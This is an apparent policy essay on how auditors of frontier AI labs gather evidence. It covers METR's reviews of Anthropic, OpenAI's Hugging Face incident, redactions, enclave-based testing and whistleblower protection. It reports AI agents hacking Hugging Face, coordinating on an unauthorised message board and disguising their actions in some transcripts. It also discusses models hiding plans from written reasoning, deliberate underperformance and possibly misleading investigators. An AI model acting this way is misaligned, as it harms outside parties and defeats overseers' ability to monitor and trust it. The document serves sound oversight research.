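The estimate depends quite heavily on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure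 were nearer 1.3 or 3.

An auditor needs internal scores to make this estimate but doesn't need to interview anyone. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 alongside its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that the company hadn't released. More interviews wouldn't have fixed the two problems METR warned about: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

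Test scores can't show why models are improving faster. METR used compute records to confidently rule out that Anthropic had simply sped up the growth of its training compute. It then guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely did research entirely on its own. An auditor could see some of this in usage logs, but logs don't show how long a researcher would have taken without the model. The interviews helped with this question, though METR said only that they were "consistent with" AI doubling the pace of progress.

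METR was least sure about the future. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Auditors can't test next year's model, so they have to rely on the company's data and on how its researchers interpret it. thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so the team seems to have changed its mind because of the internal evidence. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how much the interviews contributed.

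METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An auditor with both versions could find this discrepancy without questioning any engineers, and might well miss it by only interviewing staff.

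### Why METR gave the Slack polls little weight

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain from the company's best internal model. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier for the model Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

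Suppose staff work takes up half the time between one model and the next, and training runs that AI can't shorten take up the other half. If staff then work 12 times as fast, the cycle still takes about 54% as long as before, so the company moves less than twice as fast. The even split is invented, but the example shows that a sincere answer of 12 is compatible with METR's estimate of about two.

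Auditors can count code instead of asking staff how productive they feel, but someone still has to interpret the count. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but he assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. An auditor could check Kwa's assumption by reading a sample of the code. She could also ask the engineers who review it whether models write longer programs than people do, which is a much more useful question than how productive they feel.

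### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had relied on staff opinion for a more serious purpose in its risk report of February 2026, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that the company based most of its finding about the model's capabilities on a survey of 16 employees.

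Sixteen people are too few to rule out substantial disagreement among staff. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had said that the model couldn't do a researcher's job, up to about 17% of staff might still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the few who disagreed had done the most to test the model's limits, their view would matter more than the majority's.

METR also criticised how Anthropic framed the survey. Framing and coarse questions can change the result even when everyone answers honestly. For example, an employee who thinks a model could do 80% of a junior researcher's work would probably answer no if asked whether it could replace one. A yes-or-no form would record the same answer for her and for a colleague who thinks the model is useless. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more response options.

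Anthropic also wrongly counted one missing response to a question as a negative one. Somebody who skips a question may be unsure or just busy. One answer is about 6% of a sample of 16. An auditor who saw only the company's summary couldn't have caught the error. Auditors need to see the individual answers, but not the names of the staff who gave them.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It also objected that the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

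This is a good case for the developers' side of the necessity argument, since tests and public experience supported a conclusion that the survey couldn't. But employees may still know something useful, even if the survey was poor. Redwood Research would be most interested in the views of employees who clearly understand the question in detail, and would like the company to explain why it believes its estimate. An auditor would probably learn more from three such employees describing what they have watched the model do than from 16 answers on a form.

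### Developers who felt faster than they were

Self-reports also change with the wording of the question. In a separate survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it studied. METR suspects they had in mind earlier findings that people judge their own productivity badly.

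The best known of these findings came from a trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

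An auditor who interviewed these programmers would have got both the size and the direction of the effect wrong. The programmers had just done the work and had no obvious reason to lie, but they could not compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken otherwise. The trial was designed to make that comparison.

The result is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a later experiment in which programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both figures included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the experiment was missing some of the people and tasks that AI helped most. By then, many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason.

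METR asked the programmers and learned that they were holding back tasks. The timings wouldn't have revealed this, because they covered only the tasks that people had submitted. The programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed, but these programmers could accurately report what they had chosen to do. An auditor should therefore be more sceptical of an employee's estimate of an effect than of her account of what she did or saw.

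### A wrong answer about training

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report shows how asking a company a second time can correct the record. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, partly because they couldn't reliably hide their reasoning on complex tasks. The argument depended on how Anthropic had trained the models, because a model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out of its written reasoning and still follow it.

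METR had therefore included this kind of training in the checklist of assumptions it asked Anthropic to confirm. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the models' reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The correction gave METR more reason to worry that the models could act on motives they hadn't written down. This concern was one of METR's three significant disagreements in the final review. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because the models weren't very capable. But an auditor who had accepted the first answer would have trusted the models' written reasoning too much, and that mistake would have mattered more with a more capable model.

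Anthropic's training records might have shown the pressure if METR had been able to search them. But METR had read the full report and a draft critique by Anthropic's own staff, and it still needed to ask. Anthropic didn't have the right answer ready either, so the question was useful mainly because it made someone there check again. METR didn't need to read anyone's messages for that to happen.

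The review offers much weaker evidence about confidential interviews. METR wanted to speak to employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, so that they couldn't repeat them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had managed to interview only one person. That person's account didn't substantially differ from the company's, but one interview can't show that the rest of the staff would have agreed.

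Several items on the checklist would be hard to confirm any other way. METR asked whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and whether the company knew of anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. An auditor can't test for a fact that nobody has mentioned. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. Because Anthropic's first answer turned out to be wrong, an auditor should probably treat such answers as a list of things to check.

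METR also asked Anthropic to make the checklist available to its employees so that they could review the company's answers. This safeguard takes little effort and intrudes on nobody. An engineer who knows an answer is wrong can point it out without the auditor having to guess whom to interview.

### The missing transcripts at OpenAI

An auditor who interviewed OpenAI's engineers during the Hugging Face attack would have learned very little about what the company's agents were doing. OpenAI wasn't aware at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

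Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, therefore worked mainly from transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. They had about 285 transcripts during their first two visits to OpenAI, at the end of July and in early August. They asked how OpenAI had selected them and learned that it had searched for signs of steps in the intrusion. This search was a sensible way to find the attackers, but it could miss agents that had helped plan or discuss the attack without carrying out those steps.

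After the investigators pointed out gaps in this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts in mid-August, some of which they already had. It had selected these with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board during the incident. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total. To check whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

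Reaching that conclusion required both staff and records. OpenAI's staff could explain how they had chosen the transcripts, which the transcripts didn't show. But a researcher's assurance that the set was complete would have been much weaker evidence than the check on 100 messages. If the investigation had ended after the two days OpenAI first planned, the public account would have been based on less than a quarter of the transcripts.

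The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, well before the period under investigation. One pointed out that OpenAI had sometimes trained agents to collaborate with other agents, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. An auditor couldn't have got these useful leads about the incident's causes from the July transcripts. But Wijk and colleagues couldn't check the explanation about training within the scope of their investigation, so it remains one researcher's suggestion.

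Records can also be false. The investigators estimated that in more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately disguised what it was doing. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They saw no sign that an agent had altered the logs afterwards, but they couldn't rule it out. As models get better at hacking, auditors will have more reason to compare the logs with records the models couldn't access and with what people remember.

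Even a complete set of records does not guarantee an accurate account. Most of the transcripts were too long for a person to read, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and one agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model, and the investigators acknowledged that it might have deliberately misled them, though they noticed no specific case.

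METR now wants future investigators to have evidence from staff as well as from tests and records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's list includes complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data for similar behaviour. Searching that data would let investigators check for themselves whether training had taught the agents to cooperate in this way.

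### Which questions need staff

These cases suggest that an auditor should decide whether she needs employees by looking at each question separately.

| Question | Where to start | When to ask staff |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the company's models improving? | Scores from released and unreleased models | Rarely |
| Does the public report match what the company knows? | The private version and the data behind it | Only to explain a difference |
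| What can a model do? | New tests and earlier results | Briefly, to learn whether anyone has seen it do better, and how |
| How did the company train it? | Training records | To learn which records matter, and to query a vague answer |
| Why is research speeding up? | Records of computing power, spending and AI use | To learn how researchers' work has changed |
| What did agents do during an incident? | Complete logs | To learn how staff selected the logs and what they noticed |
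| Has the company left something out? | Records that the auditor picks at random | Always |
| How much more productive do employees feel? | Measurements of what they produce | Seldom, and without names |

A developer could fairly use the table to refuse some requests. For example, an auditor who only wants to know how fast the models are improving doesn't need 15 interviews. But the developer can't refuse every interview on the grounds that it has already supplied the documents, because someone has to be able to tell the auditor how the company chose them.

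An auditor who needs help from staff doesn't necessarily need their private messages. Interviewing the two people who assembled a set of logs intrudes on them less than searching a year of their Slack conversations, and is usually quicker. She should also ask them about particular events, because a question like "How dangerous is this model?" will mostly get her an opinion. An engineer can answer "Have you seen this model get around its monitoring?" from memory, and the auditor can then look for the log.

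Auditors will probably rely more on records and less on staff accounts as agents do more of a company's work and employees watch less of it. In an incident involving 1,200 agents, no person saw most of what happened. But records are most convincing when an auditor can check them against another source. If an engineer remembers a model reaching the internet one night in September and the log has no entry for it, the auditor should find out whether the log is complete before deciding that the engineer is mistaken.

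## Whether sharing capability information adds to the danger

Outsiders need to see the evidence behind an auditor's finding to check it, but developers argue that publishing some of that evidence would be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. He thinks a general idea can also be hazardous without the details, because people can learn from it what to try.

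Developers worry about attackers, who might learn how to misuse a model, and about rivals, who might learn how to build an equally capable one sooner. Both risks depend heavily on how much detail is shared. For example, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters. SecureBio could safely publish a finding that the model helps a novice more than a textbook does, but it should leave out which laboratory mistakes the model corrected.

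The AI company Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) applies only to hazards from information about how to make AI more capable, and expressly excludes risks to the company's public relations and reputation. The two kinds of risk are harder to separate in practice, because one paragraph can both help a rival and make the company look bad.

### Anthropic's redactions

METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, the terms let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

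METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the table or the rest of the text accounted for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. thezvi notes that Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so the public got a summary of that description.

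Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public can read METR's conclusion about them but not how METR reached it. Since METR's view of the bottlenecks kept changing, an outside expert might well have found a mistake in the analysis. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR wrote that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, argued that publishing "exactly what is driving the speedup" would worsen the risks METR was worried about. If AI progress is already moving faster than safety work at Anthropic, helping several rivals match its pace would create the same problem at each of them. He called the decision a tradeoff and said the company was still assessing it.

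This argument is reasonable for training methods that rivals don't know. It is weaker for measurements of how fast the company is progressing, since a rival can't copy a growth rate. The most encouraging fact for a rival may be that such a large acceleration is possible, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish that. According to thezvi, OpenAI released data later in November on its own models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time. At least one competitor therefore thought it could publish a record of its progress.

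METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the evidence somewhat less useful as a guide for a rival, though a rival could copy a useful technique without knowing how much it had contributed. It also makes the redactions a greater loss, because a second group of experts would help most with ambiguous evidence.

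METR does not object to redactions in general. METR (2025) had accepted the redactions in that year's sabotage report and found that the public version marked them accurately. In March 2026, METR read another unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which again discussed what Anthropic had removed. This record makes METR's dissatisfaction in November more persuasive.

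### The auditor, the regulator and the public

McCandlish's reasons mostly concern publication. Anthropic showed METR most of what METR requested, including the evidence it later redacted, so it evidently thought a trusted auditor could see this material safely. Anthropic also kept a few items from METR, which is easiest to defend when an item would help a thief a lot and the auditor very little. For example, an auditor measuring the pace of research probably doesn't need to know how the company guards its weights.

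Regulators don't train competing models, so showing them the full report wouldn't directly help a rival. The danger is that someone might steal the report or an official might leak it. EU law already restricts what the European Commission may do with business secrets, and a developer worried about theft could ask officials to read the most sensitive pages at its office. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea and thinks Congress should want to see the full report. A few cleared staff could read it for a committee, which would be much safer than printing it in a hearing record.

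The argument for withholding information is strongest when the audience is the public, because publication reaches every rival and attacker at once and nobody can reverse it. But the public also loses the most from redactions. Based on the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Readers who want to know whether a company has reached a limit it set for itself have a strong interest in the evidence, even if they have no use for its training methods.

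The redactions could therefore be right for the public version but still a poor reason to keep the full report from a regulator. A regulator that had read it could tell the public whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions. Outsiders still could not check the evidence themselves, but they would no longer depend on one auditor's judgement.

Future reports on Anthropic may have fewer gaps. Under the company's embedded evaluator programme, Reuters reported, Anthropic can require only "narrowly defined" redactions. McCandlish said the acceleration study began well before that programme and was separate from it.

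### Leaks and commercial motives

Developers can reply that even a trustworthy auditor adds to the danger, because a secret is more likely to leak as more people learn it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 500 employees know it, the chance of a leak that year is about 39.4%, and telling six auditors raises it to about 39.7%. If only ten employees know it, telling the same six auditors raises the chance from about 1.0% to 1.6%. A company should therefore probably be most careful with facts it already keeps from nearly all its own staff.

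The calculation leaves out the auditor's computers, which may be easier to break into than the developer's. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point left exposed by mistake, but failed. METR described both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

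There has been at least one serious leak after a developer shared a model with outsiders. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had distributed the model without restricting access to the underlying files. An embedded evaluator using the developer's own hardware poses much less risk of such a leak.

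METR restricts what its own staff know to limit the damage a leak could do. Staff refer to unreleased models by METR's codenames, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". The researchers testing the model work on a secret copy of METR's code that their colleagues can't open.

METR's policy also warns staff about less obvious leaks. The name of a calendar event may appear on a screen outside a meeting room, and a bet on a public forecasting market can reveal inside knowledge. The policy also tells staff not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model. If they denied having access to four companies' new models and then declined to comment on a fifth, a listener could guess that METR had access to the fifth. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps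 a log of slips and near misses.

These precautions seem sensible, but they limit what the public hears. METR staff may comment on developers only from public information, and outside official communications the policy asks them to avoid blanket statements, such as that no lab is close to doing a particular task. An employee who has seen an alarming unreleased model therefore can't casually warn people about it. Such warnings have to come from METR's official reports, so heavy redactions to those reports are especially harmful.

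The developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public the month METR's report appeared, and a company whose methods are ahead of its rivals' would want to protect them even if sharing them posed no danger. A company's decision to redact something is therefore weak evidence that the information is dangerous, though this doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

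One test of a company's reason for redacting capability information is whether it also withholds such information when disclosure would help the company. If a developer publishes figures on AI speeding up its research when it wants to impress investors, but redacts similar figures when they might worry a regulator, fear of helping rivals is probably not the main reason for the redactions. A company mainly worried about rivals should also be more willing to show the redacted pages to a regulator in private.

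### Matching access to risk

Developers and auditors could argue about secrecy more productively if they said what a thief could do with each kind of information. Hurel and colleagues attempt this for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, drawing on three workshops in late 2025 and consulting 39 experts in all. Their scheme has three levels of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers. At the middle level, the evaluator can see some of the model's inner workings and retrain it. At the highest level, the evaluator has the weights, architecture and training data.

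They then rate how much different kinds of access could contribute to different kinds of harm. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. The table shows some of the ratings.

| What the evaluator can do | Stealing the model | Working out how to build a similar one | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
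| Send requests and read answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Read the weights and internal states | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change the weights or safety controls | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| See training data and methods | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| See test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings give McCandlish's argument some support. METR saw records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, which most closely match the fourth row, where the risk of helping someone build a similar model is high. It also saw test scores, for which that risk is medium. On this evidence, Anthropic had a better case for redacting the training records than the scores. But the ratings are for access by an evaluator, and publishing the same information would be riskier.

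Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are still hypothetical. Google supported the project, and people from AI companies took part in the workshops, so developers' worries may have received more weight than auditors'. The paper also doesn't cover access by regulators. Even so, Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and recommend protections suited to each risk, such as logins that expire when an evaluation ends and secure environments from which evaluators can't export files.

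### Testing a model without seeing it

One of these protections is a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps data private even from whoever runs the machine. In August 2026, Google announced that outsiders had used one to test its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the problem the enclave was meant to solve. Without one, either the evaluator shows the developer the test questions, which the developer could then train its model on, or the developer gives the evaluator the model's weights and risks losing them.

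AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, ran the first test with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran another with its own prompts. Both used PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined. In outline, the evaluation worked as follows:

1. Google supplied the model, and the evaluator supplied the prompts. PySyft managed what each side submitted.
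2. The parties approved what would run. Cryptographic checks let them verify that the enclave would keep each side's material private.
3. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave, on Google Cloud's computers.
4. The evaluation finished without the evaluator seeing the weights or Google seeing the prompts.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of a Google model using an enclave. Google had previously kept outsiders' prompts confidential through contracts and promises not to log them. The enclave gives an evaluator technical evidence that Google didn't read the questions, so the evaluator can reuse them on the next model. This would be particularly useful for a government institute whose hacking questions are secret.

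The evaluator still has to trust the enclave, which in this case ran on the cloud service of the company under test. The cryptographic checks reduce this problem, but they cover only what the enclave's designers chose to measure, or record as a digital fingerprint. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), based on an audit of a similar system, advises developers to measure all critical data and never to trust anything unmeasured (a TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an enclave). If a settings file were left unmeasured, for example, someone could change how the enclave behaved and the checks might still pass.

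The test also can't show that the developer supplied the right model. A company could put a weaker version in the enclave and keep a stronger one for its own programmers. An auditor could compare the fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the model customers use, but this wouldn't reveal a model she didn't know about.

A set of prompts is also a much simpler test than an attempt to break into a network, which may take many hours and require the model to use other software. An auditor who can't see the weights can't study what happens inside the model. The pilot therefore solves the problem of leaked test questions fairly well, but leaves most of the auditor's other problems unsolved.

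A similar arrangement could help outsiders check part of METR's assessment. Anthropic could load its private benchmark scores into an enclave, and an outside statistician could submit a program that estimates how much progress has accelerated. Only the estimate and its margin of error would leave the enclave. If METR had recorded a fingerprint of the scores it saw, the statistician could confirm that she was analysing the same data. She could then test METR's calculation without seeing the scores, though she couldn't tell whether Anthropic had given METR all of them, or why progress had sped up.

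### How much secrecy is justified

Nobody has good figures on how often auditors leak information. Hurel and colleagues found no comprehensive system for publicly reporting incidents in which people misuse or exploit AI models. Developers and auditors could publish yearly counts of leaks and near misses, along with the number of people who had access. If auditors leaked no more often per person than employees with the same access, developers would have much less reason to withhold information from them.

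It would also help to measure what a rival could learn from the redacted pages. A neutral body could show them, under strict confidentiality, to researchers who had recently left other leading developers and ask which items were new. If the researchers already knew nearly all the techniques, the redactions would protect very little, but several new items would make McCandlish's case much stronger.

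The effect of redactions on public understanding is probably the easiest thing to measure. One group of experts could read the public version of METR's report and another the full version, and both could estimate how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. If both groups estimated an acceleration of about two times, with similar confidence, the redactions would have done little harm. A large difference would show that readers of the public version were missing something important, and in that case officials, at least, should see the full text.

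Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives a company an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, so the company could agree in advance to a date for reviewing each redaction. Details of how to steal a model or make a weapon should stay secret for longer. If a developer still withheld a method after its rivals had published it, fear of helping those rivals could no longer be the reason.

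## Whether staff can speak freely to auditors

An engineer who knows that a log is incomplete won't tell an auditor if she is too afraid of her employer. Suppose a model copied files it should not have touched, and a manager told the team to leave this out of the safety report. An auditor asks one of the engineers, with a company lawyer in the room, whether she knows of any unreported incidents, and she says no. The auditor has learned very little, because an engineer with nothing to report would have given the same answer. The interview may do harm if the auditor then writes that staff confirmed the record was complete.

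A legal duty to answer would help the engineer by letting her tell her manager that she had no choice. But she may be the person who switched off the monitoring that night, and her answer could get her fired or, if the model hurt someone, help to convict her. She therefore needs protection from her employer and, if she has to answer, from the person asking the questions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

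OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired say the company objected to their contact with evaluators. In a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the company cited how he had communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, although talking to METR was his job. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or put the reason in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had spent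 months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access.

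OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns, saying in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A research leader also told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter by the three dismissed researchers, including that it keep its promise to admit outside auditors.

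According to CNBC (2026), Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to him and outside groups. This second-hand report of a fear isn't evidence that OpenAI searched anyone's phone or planned to. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer may have good legal reasons for not publishing what it knows about a former employee, and giving trade secrets to a friendly nonprofit can be misconduct. But how freely the remaining staff talk to auditors depends on what they believe happened. Even if Korbak did break a rule when he talked to METR, his colleagues still don't know what the rule was, so they are safest telling auditors as little as possible.

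OpenAI could reduce this problem without discussing the three cases by stating clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The letter asked the company to do this, in a passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

AI workers had asked for similar assurances in 2024, after Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a promise not to criticise the company and risking the loss of their vested shares. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the term and that the company had removed it from recent exit documents. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former workers with ties to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published a letter asking companies not to retaliate against staff who voice safety concerns, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. They complained that confidentiality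 agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them.

### Apollo Research's agreement

The agreement that Apollo Research and OpenAI announced in November 2026 sets out how one group of outsiders may talk to OpenAI's staff:

- Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI selects them, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News.
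- If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio reported.
- Apollo must keep a record of formal conversations and do its work on OpenAI's equipment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).
- Apollo needs an attestation from OpenAI to publish anything staff say that it can't establish independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi.

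Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that a model's monitoring was off for two days. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If the records are unclear, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal, but presumably not what the engineer said.

There are some good arguments for these rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that evaluators will publish trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. An engineer chatting over lunch may not consider which details are secret. Attestation also keeps rumours out of published reports. Anthropic's first formal answer to METR about how it had trained its models was wrong, so an engineer's casual remark could easily be wrong too.

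A list of authorised employees might also protect the people on it. If OpenAI has told an engineer in writing that she may discuss a model with Apollo, dismissing her for doing so will be harder. Korbak's account suggests that this isn't enough, because he was an official contact and says he lost his job over how he carried out that role. The permission would need to cover what she says as well as whom she talks to.

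The main objection is that the company chooses which staff the auditors can speak to. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale argued that employees help outside researchers find the researchers' own blind spots. But an employee who knows about something Apollo has overlooked may be someone Apollo would not think to suggest and OpenAI does not want to authorise. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but this helps only if they know whom to ask for.

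The rule about unapproved employees is worse, because it mostly affects people who want to tell Apollo something the company hasn't arranged for it to hear. An engineer who trusted her managers could ask them to add her to the list, but one who feared them would learn that Apollo had to involve OpenAI before it could hear from her. Even if Apollo withheld her name, OpenAI might guess who she was from the subject and the date.

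A request for attestation can expose a source in the same way. If only three people knew that the monitoring was off, asking OpenAI to confirm this would suggest that one of them talked. Apollo could reduce this risk by looking for the monitoring records first, or by asking OpenAI about several incidents at once.

The company doesn't have to control contact this tightly. In 2025, Anthropic let METR contact its employees privately, so an engineer there could reach METR without the company hearing about it first. This led to only one interview before METR's review came out, so permission to talk doesn't guarantee that people will come forward.

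By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the plans, that assessors had contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae, so outsiders can't judge the dispute. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

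The argument does show that Apollo is willing to criticise OpenAI openly during an assessment. Apollo risks losing its access by doing this, whereas an engineer who made the same complaint would risk her job.

### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws make it illegal to punish someone for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people. An engineer who wants to talk to an auditor therefore needs to know whether the auditor is one of those people.

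| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who gets protection | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Extended to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Workers, former workers, job applicants and contractors | The employer's reporting channel, national authorities and EU bodies; the public in limited cases |
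| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress and their managers |

None of the three includes private evaluators such as METR or Apollo among those whom employees can tell. SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even if they had revealed a serious danger.

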